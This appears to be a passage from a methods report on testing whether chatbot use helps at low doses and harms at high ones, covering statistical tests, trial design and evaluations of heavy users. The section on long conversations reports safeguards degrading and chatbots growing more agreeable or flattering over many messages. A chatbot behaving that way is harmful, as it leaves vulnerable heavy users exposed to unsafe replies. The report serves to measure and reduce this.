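In this example, no amount of use is worse than a smaller amount. The parabola nevertheless peaks at 29 minutes, and extending it beyond the data would put the break-even point just under an hour. With 1,000 people in each group, the squared term would typically have a t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of −3.0, which gives p = 0.003.

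A parabola that climbs steeply and then slows down has to fall eventually, because it cannot stay flat. Simonsohn (2025) shows this in *Bending Over Backwards* with a published study of AI use at work. In that study, 188 workers rated their AI use from 1 to 7, and their supervisors rated their creativity. The study reported that people are most creative with moderate use. About 38% of the workers scored between 1 and 2 on AI use, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. When Simonsohn dropped the lightest users, the decline among the heaviest users disappeared, although the heaviest users' data had not changed. The steep rise among people who hardly used AI had produced the apparent harm of heavy use.

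Control variables can cause the same problem. Kostyshak (2017), in *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships*, points out that an outcome may have a curved relationship with a control variable but not with the variable of interest. For example, loneliness might be highest among the young and the old, while heavy chatbot users are mostly young. If researchers then adjust for age with a straight line, some of the curve between age and loneliness can appear as a curve between chatbot use and loneliness.

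A quick check is to repeat the regression with the logarithm of minutes. If well-being really falls beyond 30 minutes, it also falls beyond the logarithm of 30, so a real turning point remains after the change of scale. If the turning point disappears, it was probably an artifact of fitting a parabola.

### Testing the slope at both ends

Lind and Mehlum (2010), in *With or Without U?*, test directly whether the outcome changes direction. They choose a range of doses, calculate the slope of the fitted curve at each end, and infer a reversal only if both slopes differ significantly from zero and have opposite signs.

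The table applies the test to the invented curve effect = 0.04d − 0.002d², using invented standard errors. Here d is minutes of use per day and ranges from 1 to 28, roughly the range of use in the four-week ChatGPT trial.

| Dose | Slope (SD per minute) | Standard error | t-value | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | +0.036 | 0.012 | 3.0 | 0.001 |
| 28 minutes | −0.072 | 0.040 | −1.8 | 0.036 |

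The p-value of the whole test is the larger of the two slopes' p-values, 0.036. Researchers don't need to correct it for having run two tests, because both slopes have to be significant. The upper slope is twice as steep as the lower one but estimated less precisely, since few people use the chatbot that much. With half as many participants, both standard errors would be about 1.4 times as large, the upper slope would have a p-value of 0.10, and the test would no longer detect a reversal.

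In the 2007 working paper, Lind and Mehlum apply the test to 232 observations of income and inequality from 29 countries. The squared term has a t-value of 2.89, but the slope at the richest end has one of only 1.85 (p = 0.03), so the evidence for a hump is weaker than the squared term suggests. They also describe an equivalent check, which is whether the 90% confidence interval for the turning point lies entirely within the chosen range. (Anyone who programs the test from the working paper should follow its formula, which requires both slopes to be significant. A sentence just before it implies that one is enough.)

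Lind and Mehlum suggest testing a range narrower than that of the data when researchers want to know that the reversal is more than marginal. For chatbot use, the 5th to 95th percentiles would be a reasonable choice, so that one person who talks for five hours a day doesn't set the upper end of the range.

The test's main weakness is that it relies on the fitted curve having the right form. In the levelling-off example, the true slope at 40 minutes is zero, but the parabola's slope there is −0.055 SD per ten minutes. A larger sample then makes the test more likely to indicate a reversal that does not exist. The expected t-value is −1.6 with 1,000 people per group, which is not quite significant, and −2.2 with 2,000, which is significant.

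### Fitting two straight lines

Uri Simonsohn's two-lines test (*Two Lines*, 2018) does not assume a particular curve. Researchers split the data at a breakpoint, fit one straight line to people below it and another to people above it, and conclude that the relation reverses if both slopes are significant and have opposite signs. Because the lines need not meet, each slope estimates the average trend on its side, whatever the shape of the curve there. In the levelling-off example with the breakpoint at 20 minutes, the first line rises by 0.10 SD per ten minutes and the second is flat, so there is no reversal.

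The difficult part is choosing the breakpoint. According to its documentation, the R function *twolines* first fits a flexible curve and finds its most extreme interior value. Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" rule then shifts the breakpoint to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) reports simulations in which this rule detected real reversals more often than the alternatives did. Splitting at the peak of a parabola did worst, followed by fitting three lines with a flat section in the middle. In the same simulations, Lind and Mehlum's test classified a logarithmic curve, which never reverses direction, as U-shaped every time under some realistic conditions.

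On the creativity data, the two-lines test gave a p-value of 0.81.

Soon after the test appeared, Yair Heller found that it gave false positives about 20% of the time, instead of 5%, in a case where outcomes varied more on the flat side of the curve than on the other side. This could easily happen in chatbot studies, because heavy users may vary more than light users, as they do with social media, where heavy users more often report both very high and very low life satisfaction. Simonsohn fixed the problem with robust standard errors, which do not assume equal variation at all doses. Researchers using the test should check that their software applies them.

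The test can also miss a real reversal. The second slope is an average over everyone above the breakpoint, so if more use harms only the heaviest 5% of users, the benefit to the larger number of other users above the breakpoint may outweigh that harm. Researchers choose the breakpoint to make the test sensitive, not to estimate the turning point, so they should not use it to advise people on how many minutes are safe.

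The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a more basic objection in *Post publication review succeeds* (2017), rejecting the framework of hypothesis tests and false-positive rates that both Simonsohn and Heller used. One alternative to testing for a U-shape is to estimate the helpful and harmful processes separately, for instance relief after conversations and lost time with friends. That would be more informative than the sign of their combined effect. But someone deciding whether to limit daily use still needs to know at what dose the combined effect starts to fall, and how certain that is.

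When a study assigns only a few amounts of chatbot use, fitting two lines adds little. Researchers can compare the groups directly, for example 10 minutes with none and 60 minutes with 10. They should choose the middle dose before seeing the results. If they pick whichever middle group did best, its result is probably partly luck, and the comparison with the highest dose will exaggerate the decline.

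### Flexible curves with simultaneous confidence bands

A *spline* joins short curved pieces smoothly, so data from light users have little influence on its shape among heavy users. Most software draws a 95% band around the curve, but the 95% usually applies to each dose separately. The true curve will fall outside the band at some dose much more often than 5% of the time, and a researcher who searches the plot for a decline has many chances to find one.

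A *simultaneous* band covers the whole curve with 95% confidence. To construct one, researchers simulate thousands of curves that are consistent with the estimated uncertainty and record each one's largest distance from the fitted curve, in standard errors. The distance that 95% of the simulated curves stay within sets the band's half-width. It might be 2.9 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, which makes the band about 50% wider.

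To test for a reversal, researchers should put this band around the slope of the curve instead of the curve itself. If the band is entirely above zero at a lower dose and entirely below zero at a higher one, the data support a turning point between those doses. This method needs more data than the two-lines test, but it shows where the change occurs.

Simonsohn objects that flexible models require researchers to choose how much to smooth, and that one choice can produce an apparent U where another does not. Fixing an automatic rule in advance addresses the temptation to try several choices, but smoothing can still flatten a sharp peak.

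Kostyshak's test is based on how much smoothing the data need. Researchers smooth the data until the curve has at most one valley and no peaks, then use resampling to judge whether a truly U-shaped relation would have needed that much smoothing. This tests whether a relation is more complicated than a U, but it does not establish a reversal, because a curve that rises throughout would also pass. To test for a reversal, researchers would need the related test, which is based on how much smoothing it takes to remove every turn. *Testing nonparametric shape restrictions* (2019) instead expresses a shape as a set of conditions on the sign of the slope over successive intervals.

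### Testing a set of shapes chosen in advance

Drug researchers face a similar problem, since they rarely know the shape of a dose-response curve before a trial. One of their methods is MCP-Mod, short for "multiple comparison procedure" and "modelling". The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology* (2014) endorses it for exploratory dose-finding trials. It has four steps:

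1. Before the trial, the researchers list plausible curves, such as a straight line, a curve that levels off and one that rises and falls.
2. For each curve, they calculate a weighted sum of the group averages, called a contrast, with weights that match the curve's shape.
3. They test all the contrasts, with a correction for testing several. If none is significant, they have no evidence that the dose matters.
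4. Otherwise they fit the best-supported curve, or average several, and use it to estimate the dose they are looking for.

The agency accepts any measure of dose with ordered values and interpretable differences, so minutes a day would qualify. The third step requires at least three doses, including zero, and the fourth requires at least four. The method's developers recommend four to seven active doses spanning more than a tenfold range, with three to seven candidate curve shapes. Researchers may miss the true shape if they include too few, but they waste data if they include too many. In simulations, MCP-Mod performed more consistently than methods that compare each dose separately with placebo, some of which did well for one true curve and badly for another.

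In the third step, a significant contrast for an inverted U is easy to misread as evidence of a reversal, but it shows only that the curve is not flat. In the levelling-off example with 1,000 people per group, the expected t-value is 5.5 for the contrast with the correct shape and 3.0 for an inverted U that peaks at 20 minutes, so both would be significant. Researchers who use MCP-Mod should therefore follow it with a direct test of whether the outcome declines between a middle dose and the highest one.

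The same applies to the trial of relationship-seeking chatbots. Kirk and colleagues fitted straight, quadratic and cubic curves and chose between them with likelihood-ratio tests and AIC, a measure of fit that penalises each additional coefficient. This is a sound way to choose a curve to describe the data, but their claim that moderate strength was most appealing depends on the difference between strengths +0.5 and +1. The contrasts in their methods compare all positive with all negative strengths, −0.5 with +0.5, and −1 with +1, so none isolates that difference. With about 400 people at each strength and up to 20 ratings per person, the published data may well be enough to test it.

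### How uncertain a crossover can be

Suppose that users of a warm chatbot differ in loneliness from users of a plain one by

difference = a + g × d

at d minutes a day, where negative numbers favour the warm version. The lines cross at d = −a/g. If a is −0.06 SD and g is +0.01 SD per minute, the warm version is better below six minutes a day and worse above.

Dividing one uncertain number by another can give a very uncertain result. Most software uses the *delta method*, an approximation that always gives a finite interval symmetric around the estimate. Lind and Mehlum recommend Fieller's method for turning points, which are also ratios, because the delta method can be very inaccurate in small samples. For a crossover, Fieller's interval contains every dose at which the two versions do not differ significantly. The table assumes a correlation of −0.75 between the errors in a and g.

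| Relative sample size | Standard error of a | Standard error of g | 95% interval for the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 3.9 to 8.2 minutes |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.3 to 12.9 minutes |
| 0.44 | 0.045 | 0.006 | Any dose |

In the middle row, both a and g are significant at the 5% level, but the crossover could be anywhere from less than a minute to nearly thirteen minutes. The delta method would give an interval of 2.1 to 9.9 minutes, which is too narrow. In the last row, g is no longer significant, so the two lines could be parallel and the estimated crossover at six minutes is not meaningful.

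Even a narrow interval depends on the differences changing linearly with dose, so researchers should still confirm the sign directly at both a low and a high assigned dose.

### Choosing the doses

A good choice of doses can reduce the required sample size more than any refinement of the analysis. On the invented curve, 10 minutes of use a day has an effect of 0.20 SD, 15 minutes 0.15 SD and 25 minutes −0.25 SD. A trial needs about 12,600 people to detect the difference between 10 and 15 minutes with 80% power, but fewer than 200 to detect the difference between 10 and 25 minutes. However, the trial with widely spaced doses locates the turning point only roughly.

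The FDA's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), the US version of the international guideline ICH E4, recommends testing a placebo and at least two doses, preferably more, over as wide a range as is safe and practical. Researchers often discover at the end of a trial that their doses were all too high or all too low, so the guideline suggests planning an interim analysis so that they can change the range. Including a group with no exposure can make a trial partly useful even if all its doses were too high.

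Groups assigned to 0, 10, 30 and 60 minutes would just meet the minimum for modelling a curve with MCP-Mod, but the nonzero doses would span only a sixfold range. Adding a 5-minute group would widen the range to twelvefold and improve the estimate at the low end, where a benefit is most likely.

The guideline also describes how a trial can create a false inverted U. If doctors raise the dose until a patient improves, the patients who respond worst end up on the highest doses, and the drug appears to stop working at those doses. An app that sends extra check-ins to users who are still lonely, or a tutoring programme that gives struggling pupils more sessions, would produce the same pattern. Assigning fixed amounts to separate groups prevents this.

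Separate groups show only the average curve, though. To see individual curves, researchers would have to give each person several doses in turn, which is suitable, according to the guideline, when effects appear and fade quickly. Mood after a conversation might qualify, but dependence probably would not, since someone who becomes attached during a month of heavy use will still be attached the next month.

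When participants choose their own use, heavy users are usually scarce. Suppose 5% of 2,000 people use a chatbot for more than half an hour a day. Comparing those 100 people with the other 1,900 has 80% power only for differences of about 0.29 SD or more. If the researchers had recruited equal numbers of lighter and heavier users, the same sample size would be enough to detect a difference of 0.13 SD. Researchers should recruit by level of use where possible, report how many people are above each dose, and end the curve at the highest dose with data.

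Putting people into bands such as "0 to 10 minutes" and "10 to 30 minutes" does not solve the problem. Kostyshak notes that neighbouring bands near a turning point must have similar averages, so tests between them have little power. Banding also groups someone at 11 minutes with someone at 29 rather than with someone at 9.

### How many people a trial needs

For two equal groups and an outcome with a standard deviation of 1, the usual formula is

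people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in SD)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test and 0.84 to 80% power. An effect of 0.10 SD requires about 1,570 people per group, or 3,140 in total. That is enough to compare two chatbot versions at one amount of use.

Showing that the better version becomes the worse one takes two comparisons, say at 10 and at 60 minutes. Suppose one version is better by 0.10 SD at 10 minutes and the other is better by 0.10 SD at 60. With four groups of 1,570 people (6,280 in total), each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so the chance that both do is only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Raising the chance of confirming both to 80% requires 89% power for each comparison, which takes about 8,250 people. If the researchers predict the directions in advance and use one-sided 5% tests, as Lind and Mehlum do, about 6,700 are enough.

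With 6,280 people, a test of the interaction between version and dose would be significant 98% of the time. So researchers will often find a significant interaction but be unable to confirm that either version is worse than the other at any dose. A significant interaction alone is not enough to establish a crossover.

A trial that looks for a break-even point can use fewer participants by comparing both doses with a single group that has no chatbot. With 1,570 people in each of the three groups, the total is 4,710. But a chance fluctuation in the shared group shifts both comparisons in the same direction, and confirming a reversal requires opposite signs, so the chance of confirming both signs drops from 64% to about 61%.

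#### Using a measurement from before the trial

Much of the variation in loneliness at the end of a trial was already there at the start. If researchers adjust for a baseline score that has a correlation of r with the final score, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − r². At r = 0.85, this reduces the required sample by about 72%.

| Aim, for effects of 0.10 SD | No baseline | r = 0.50 | r = 0.70 | r = 0.85 |
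|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dose, 80% power | 3,140 | 2,360 | 1,600 | 870 |
| Two doses, 80% power for each (64% for both) | 6,280 | 4,710 | 3,200 | 1,740 |
| Two doses, 80% power for both together | 8,250 | 6,190 | 4,210 | 2,290 |

A correlation of 0.85 between baseline and follow-up scores is realistic for general mental health over a month. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, about 910 people in each of the two topic groups completed the study. Without adjustment for baseline scores, the 95% interval for the difference in emotional health would have been about ±0.09 SD. The published interval, which is adjusted, is ±0.05 SD, implying a correlation of roughly 0.84. The correlation would probably be lower over a year or for a single-question outcome. Attachment to a new chatbot may have no meaningful baseline, and a score from the first week of use cannot replace one.

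#### What raises the numbers again

People who don't follow their assignment often increase the required sample size more than any other factor. If groups assigned to 10 and 60 minutes actually differ by 25 minutes instead of 50, the difference in outcome may be half as large, and the trial would then need four times as many people. Drop-out increases the required sample size less, though it can bias the result. If 15% leave, the researchers must recruit about 18% more people than the table gives.

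Trials that assign whole classrooms need more pupils than trials that assign pupils individually, because classmates' scores resemble one another. They need 1 + (m − 1) × ICC times as many, where m is the class size and ICC is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classrooms. With 25 pupils per class and an ICC of 0.15, they need 4.6 times as many.

These calculations give the sample size needed to detect an effect. The European Medicines Agency warns that such sample sizes are usually inappropriate for estimating a dose-response curve or selecting a dose. A comparison with 80% power to detect an effect of 0.10 SD also has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.07 SD, so even an estimate of zero would not rule out a harm of 0.05 SD.

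### Errors in reported use

Random errors in self-reported minutes flatten the estimated curve, and they flatten it more when the measure has lower *reliability*, the share of its variation that reflects real differences. If use and errors both follow a bell curve and reliability is 0.6, an ordinary slope shrinks to 60% of its true size, but the coefficient of the squared term, which measures the curve's bend, shrinks to 36% (0.6²). Poor measurement therefore hides a reversal more than it hides a steady trend.

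Measurement error in self-reported use also moves the turning point. Under the same assumptions, a peak that really lies 5 minutes above average use will appear 5 ÷ 0.6 = 8.3 minutes above it, so advice based on self-reports would set the limit too high. Real usage data are skewed, so the exact figures will differ.

Errors that depend on the outcome are worse because they can create a false curve. If unhappy people tend to give extreme answers about their use, such as "never" or "all day", people who report moderate use will look happiest even if use has no effect.

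Usage logs avoid most of these errors if they cover all of a person's devices and apps. If researchers can't collect logs for everyone, they could collect them from a few hundred randomly chosen participants and use those to estimate how reliable the other participants' reported minutes are. In a trial that assigns amounts of use, the main comparison does not depend on reported minutes.

### Several outcomes

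A trial of chatbot use might measure loneliness, dependence, well-being and time with friends. If use improves all four up to a point and then has no further effect, each two-ended test has up to a 5% chance of falsely indicating a reversal. If the four outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false reversal is up to 19%.

Kirk and colleagues grouped their outcomes into families, such as preferences, attachment and psychosocial health, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction within each. This correction limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. For a family of four outcomes, researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare them in order with 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. All results up to the last one that passes count as significant. With p-values of 0.004, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.30, the first two would pass. For a reversal,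 researchers should enter the larger of the p-values from the two ends of the curve.

How tests are grouped into families matters because a weak effect passes more easily in a family with many strong ones. Kirk and colleagues rearranged their families after preregistration, but they disclosed this, and the originally planned grouping gave the same pattern of results.

Benefit on one outcome and harm on another, as with practice scores and exams, is not a reversal. ICH E4 treats desirable and undesirable effects as separate curves and leaves their weighting to judgement. Researchers can combine the outcomes into one score, but they should fix the weights before they see the data, since different weights can move or remove the break-even point.

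### What to fix before collecting data

The study of AI use and creativity was preregistered, but according to Simonsohn the preregistration did not specify the control variables or how to interpret the quadratic regression. The choice of controls mattered because the squared term was not significant without any controls (p = 0.14). The planned sample was 150 pairs, and the paper reported 188.

A preregistration for a study of reversals should settle the following:

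- **The claim.** State whether the study is looking for a turning point, a break-even point or a crossover, on which outcome, in which direction and after how many weeks.
- **The dose.** Define it as assigned minutes, logged minutes or feature strength, and explain how to treat idle time and days without data.
- **The test.** Name one main test and the two doses or ranges at which the signs must differ. For a spline, give the smoothing rule. For MCP-Mod, list the candidate shapes.
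- **The control variables.** List them, use only measurements from before assignment, and allow continuous ones such as age to have curved effects.
- **The sample size.** Give the smallest effect worth detecting at each dose, the assumed baseline correlation, the expected drop-out and the chance of confirming both signs together.
- **The rule for stopping recruitment.** Say what would justify adding participants or changing the doses, and who may see the interim results.
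- **Multiple outcomes.** Define the families and the correction.
- **A negative result.** Say how narrow the interval at the highest dose must be before the study counts as evidence against harm.

Researchers can test their analysis plan by simulating a thousand datasets from each of three curves: one that levels off, one that reverses and one that is flat. They give each dataset a realistic number of heavy users and run the planned analysis on it. If the analysis finds a reversal in much more than 5% of the datasets from the levelling-off curve, they need a different test. If it finds a reversal in only half of the datasets from the reversing curve, they need more participants or more widely spaced doses.

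Unplanned analyses can still be useful. ICH E4 encourages drug companies to search all their data for signs of a dose-response relation, but warns that such searches generate hypotheses and only occasionally give definitive answers. A chatbot company that notices a decline among heavy users in last year's logs could use that finding to choose the doses for a trial.

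## Building evaluations and product metrics that show effects on heavy users

Chatbot companies log how much each customer uses their product, including the few people who talk to it for hours a day and whom trials seldom reach. But the logs don't measure how lonely those people are, and the usual summaries, such as average minutes or the share of replies that users like, combine the heaviest users with everyone else. To notice an effect that reverses with heavy use, a developer has to plan for it in both its pre-release tests and the metrics it keeps after release.

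### What OpenAI found among heavy voice users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) compared two groups of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, in which users speak with the model in real time. Heavy users, or "power users", were those who ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on any day, and they stayed in the group for the rest of the study. The control group was a random sample of voice users.

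So that nobody had to read the conversations, the researchers had a language model search them for 25 signs of emotional use. Five broad classifiers covered loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. If one of these found something, narrower ones checked for details, such as whether the user expressed affection or the chatbot used a pet name. In total, the researchers ran about 36 million classifications on over 3 million conversations. (OpenAI's figure of nearly 40 million interactions probably counts the classifications.)

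All the classifiers flagged power users' conversations more often than other users', in some cases more than twice as often. Survey answers differed less. Of the 4,076 respondents, 1,743 were power users, and they were only slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend or to find it more comfortable than talking face to face. The survey appeared on ChatGPT's website, so it could not reach people who used ChatGPT only on their phones, and voice mode was at first available only on mobile devices.

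Emotional use was also very uneven within the heavy group. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Signs of emotional use appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. A developer who reports on "heavy users" as one group would therefore still average a small minority who use the product emotionally with many people who use it for practical tasks.

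A platform-wide average can make harm to such a group very hard to detect. Suppose that one user in a thousand is both heavy and emotional, and that a new version lowers well-being by 0.50 SD in this group and changes nothing for anyone else. The platform average falls by 0.0005 SD. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 63 million people in each arm to detect that fall with 80% power. A trial that enrolled only members of the group would need 63 people in each arm.

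Phang and colleagues placed people in the heavy-use group permanently after a single day of heavy use. People selected on an unusual day tend to return to their normal habits afterwards, which may have affected the study's results over time. A developer could reduce this drift by ranking people by their use over four weeks instead. For each power user with at least 14 days of use, the researchers also fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier. Most lines were flat or sloped down, and a small number sloped up. Some would slope up by chance, because a share calculated from a few conversations a day varies a lot. Shuffling the order of each person's days and refitting the lines would show how many upward slopes to expect if nobody had changed.

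Long conversations can also distort classifier results. When Phang and colleagues analysed conversations from the four-week trial, they counted a conversation as emotional if any single message triggered the classifier. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages would wrongly flag 5% of five-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones, so heavy users would look more emotional even if they were not. The researchers acknowledged this bias and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it. For the platform data, they classified each conversation as a whole. A developer can avoid most of the problem by calculating the share of emotional messages for each user and averaging those shares across users.

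Comparing the platform data with the trial also shows why a developer should not judge a feature's effects from data on people who chose it. On the platform, most classifiers found emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. The trial, which randomly assigned voice or text, found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations, and the chatbot's messages showed more emotional signs in text than with either voice. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

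### Testing behaviour in long and repeated conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

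Heavy users presumably have more long conversations. If a chatbot becomes less careful or more agreeable as a conversation goes on, heavy users experience different behavior from light users, in addition to using the chatbot more. Harm at high use could then come from that change in behavior rather than from the time spent, and a developer could fix it without limiting anyone's use.

Two months later, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, as described in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The term covers signs of exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. According to an addendum to the GPT-5 system card (the model's safety test report), a language model grades whether replies break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy attachment. The test therefore measures what the chatbot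 writes, not whether anyone becomes dependent on it.

The results also depend on who grades the replies. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the automated test rated the updated GPT-5 as 97% compliant and the August version as 50%, so undesired replies fell by 94%. Clinicians who rated 507 replies found that the updated model gave 42% fewer undesired replies than the older GPT-4o. OpenAI had reported that the August version already handled emotional reliance better than GPT-4o, so one would expect the clinicians to find the larger fall. The two sets of conversations may have differed in difficulty, or the automated grader may be more lenient. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the replies they rated across all the mental health topics.

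OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports tests that run over several conversations. The company had introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time.

| Risk | Conversations tested | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | Difficult conversations, no results by length | 97% compliant, up from 50% (October 2025) |
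| Suicide and self-harm | Long single conversations | Over 95% reliable (October 2025); safe replies improved by 50% (May 2026) |
| Suicide and self-harm | Several conversations | Safe replies improved by 39% (May 2026) |
| Harm to others | Long single conversations | Safe replies improved by 16% (May 2026) |
| Harm to others | Several conversations | Safe replies improved by 52% (May 2026) |

OpenAI gives no starting rates for the May results, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The company says this work covers only self-harm and harm to others. In another update, OpenAI mentions new evaluation methods that simulate extended conversations about mental health and says details will follow. The published results over repeated conversations therefore leave out emotional reliance, the risk most likely to build up over weeks of ordinary use.

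#### A test that separates length from content

Long conversations can differ from short ones in content as well as length, since people in distress may keep talking. To isolate the effect of length, testers can insert the same message after 5, 50 and 500 messages in a conversation about recipes and in one about loneliness. In the message, the user could say they would rather stay in and talk to the chatbot than go to a friend's birthday. If the replies get worse as both conversations get longer, length is a problem in itself. If they get worse only in the conversation about loneliness, the chatbot is probably responding to what the user has disclosed.

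Testers can put the same remark into the first, tenth and thirtieth sessions with a simulated user, once with the chatbot's memory on and once with it off. They should look for harmful replies and also measure whether warmth, flattery and attempts to prolong the conversation increase. Other developers can start from the prompts that Phang and colleagues used for their classifiers, which are public and include six about the chatbot's messages.

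The developer should report the failure rate at each conversation length. Suppose that a chatbot gives a harmful reply in 1% of short conversations and 10% of long ones, and that 2% of all conversations on the platform are long. The overall failure rate is about 1.2%, close to the rate for short conversations, but a user whose conversations are mostly long would get a harmful reply in nearly 10% of them.

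| | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a month | 4 | 60 |
| Share that are long | 0% | 30% |
| Failure rate per conversation | 1% | 3.7% |
| Chance of at least one failure in a month | 4% | 90% |

The last row assumes that failures are independent, which they may not be. A person whose conversations often return to the same subject may encounter a given failure repeatedly or never. But most of the gap comes from the number of conversations, which a test of single replies doesn't account for.

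### What simulated users can and cannot show

Having people hold thousands of 500-message conversations is impractical, so a developer can have a second language model play the user. Simulated users are good for studying the chatbot's side of the conversation. With them, a developer can repeat the same long exchange with two versions of a product and produce enough difficult cases to measure rare failures, without involving anyone in distress.

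Simulated users cannot show how repeated chatbot use affects a person. A simulated user has no friends to neglect and no exam to sit without help. If it writes in its thirtieth session that it feels lonelier than before, that shows only how a language model continues a story about a lonely person. Phang and colleagues make the related point that the harm from repeated use may not occur within a single conversation and may not be visible from conversations with the model.

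Simulations also cannot show how much people will use a product, because the script sets when the simulated user comes back and how long it stays. If a warmer voice harms people mainly because they talk to it for longer, a simulation that gives both versions 20 sessions will miss the harm.

Before relying on simulated users, a developer should check that the simulated conversations resemble conversations of the same length with consenting real users. Language models that play users may be more patient or articulate than people, or may give up a delusion after one polite correction. A harder test is to see whether the simulations predict known results from experiments with people. For example, developers could run simulated users on the five strengths of relationship-seeking from the trial by Kirk and colleagues and see whether the ratings also peak at moderate strength. One match would be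 weak evidence that the simulations are reliable, but a mismatch would be a good reason not to use simulated ratings to choose how warm a chatbot should be.

### Reporting results by earlier use

After release, the most useful change a developer can make is to group people by how much they used the product *before* the new version arrived. The developer could divide people into bands by their minutes of use over the previous four weeks, then compare the new version with the old one within each band. People stay in their band even if the new version changes their use, so the comparison remains fair. New customers have no earlier use, so they need their own band.

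In the four-week ChatGPT trial, Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by their total use during the trial. Socialising fell most among the heaviest users (the correlation between use and change in socialising was −0.22). Participants who socialised little at the start used the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), but that does not explain the decline among heavy users, since people who started low tended to socialise more by the end. An event during the month, such as an illness, might explain the decline. Grouping participants by their use before the trial would avoid this problem, because a later event could not have affected that use.

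#### Counting people instead of messages

The measured rate of emotional attachment depends on whether a metric counts users or messages. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users but only 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. On a service with 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people. The percentage of messages would fall if other users sent more coding questions, even if just as many people were attached.

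Counting messages distorts ratings in a different way. Suppose 95 light users have 2 conversations a week each and rate 60% of them as good, while 5 heavy users have 100 each and rate 90% as good. The heavy users account for 72% of the conversations, so the average is 82% per conversation but only 62% per user. A company that uses the per-conversation average to improve its product is mostly responding to the preferences of its heaviest users.

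Estimates for rare groups also depend on the classifier's errors. If 0.15% of users are attached and a classifier is right 99% of the time for both attached and unattached users, it will flag nearly seven unattached users for every attached one. OpenAI notes that it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases. A developer should therefore use a classifier mainly to decide whom to invite to a survey, and check a sample of its decisions before publishing a prevalence estimate.

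#### Following the heaviest users

Because the heaviest users are few, the developer should invite a larger share of them to surveys than of other users, then weight the answers when calculating platform-wide figures. Within the heavy group, it should separate emotional from practical use, again using data from before the change. A short monthly questionnaire could cover loneliness, sleep, time with other people and failed attempts to cut down. Invitations should arrive by email at random times, because a pop-up at the end of a conversation would not reach anyone who has stopped using the chatbot.

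If a new version upsets a tenth of heavy users so much that they delete the app, average well-being among the remaining users may rise. The developer should therefore keep inviting people who leave to take its surveys, and report how many left from each usage band under each version.

Phang and colleagues argue that platform users should know about and opt in to any experiment on emotional well-being. A company can follow that principle by recruiting volunteers from each usage band and then assigning them to versions. Volunteers may differ from other users, but both arms contain the same kind of volunteer.

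### Holdout groups and long-term learning

Companies often test a feature for a week or two, which is too short to detect an effect that builds up over months. For longer tests, they can keep a *holdout group*, a random share of users who stay on the old version after everyone else moves to the new one.

The best-known model comes from advertising. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) studied how Google Search users learn from the ads they see. Showing more ads, or worse ones, can raise revenue at first, but people who click on poor ads gradually learn to ignore ads. An ordinary short experiment measures the immediate gain but misses most of this learning.

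Google's researchers measured learning in two ways. The first was to show two groups different advertisements for a period and then show both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned earlier. The second was to compare people who had seen the new version of the advertisements for a long time with a new random group who saw it only that day. Google used the findings to halve the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages.

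Both designs suit chatbots, where the learned change might be attachment, or a habit of asking the chatbot first.

| Groups compared | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| New version since January and new version since this week | The effect of longer exposure to the new version |
| New version since this week and old version throughout | The immediate effect of the change |
| Both groups on the old version, after months on different ones | What remains when the exposure ends |

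If the immediate effect on mood is positive and the effect of longer exposure is negative and larger, the total effect changes from positive to negative with longer use. All the groups answer in the same week, so holidays and news events affect them equally. However, moving attached users back to a colder version to take a measurement may distress them. The developer could limit this to volunteers, or wait until it plans to retire the feature anyway.

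A chatbot company would have to change some details of this design. It has to ask users how they are doing, whereas Google could count clicks in its logs. The holdout should receive every safety fix, so that only the feature under study differs. A purely random holdout would also contain few heavy emotional users. If a service has 10 million users and one in a thousand is a heavy emotional user, a 1% holdout includes about 100 of them. That is enough to detect an effect of about 0.40 SD if the comparison group is the same size, but detecting an effect of 0.20 SD would require about 390 in each group. Holding out 4% of heavy emotional users and 1% of everyone else would provide about 400 and add only about 300 people to the holdout.

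### An A/B test in which extra use cancels part of the benefit

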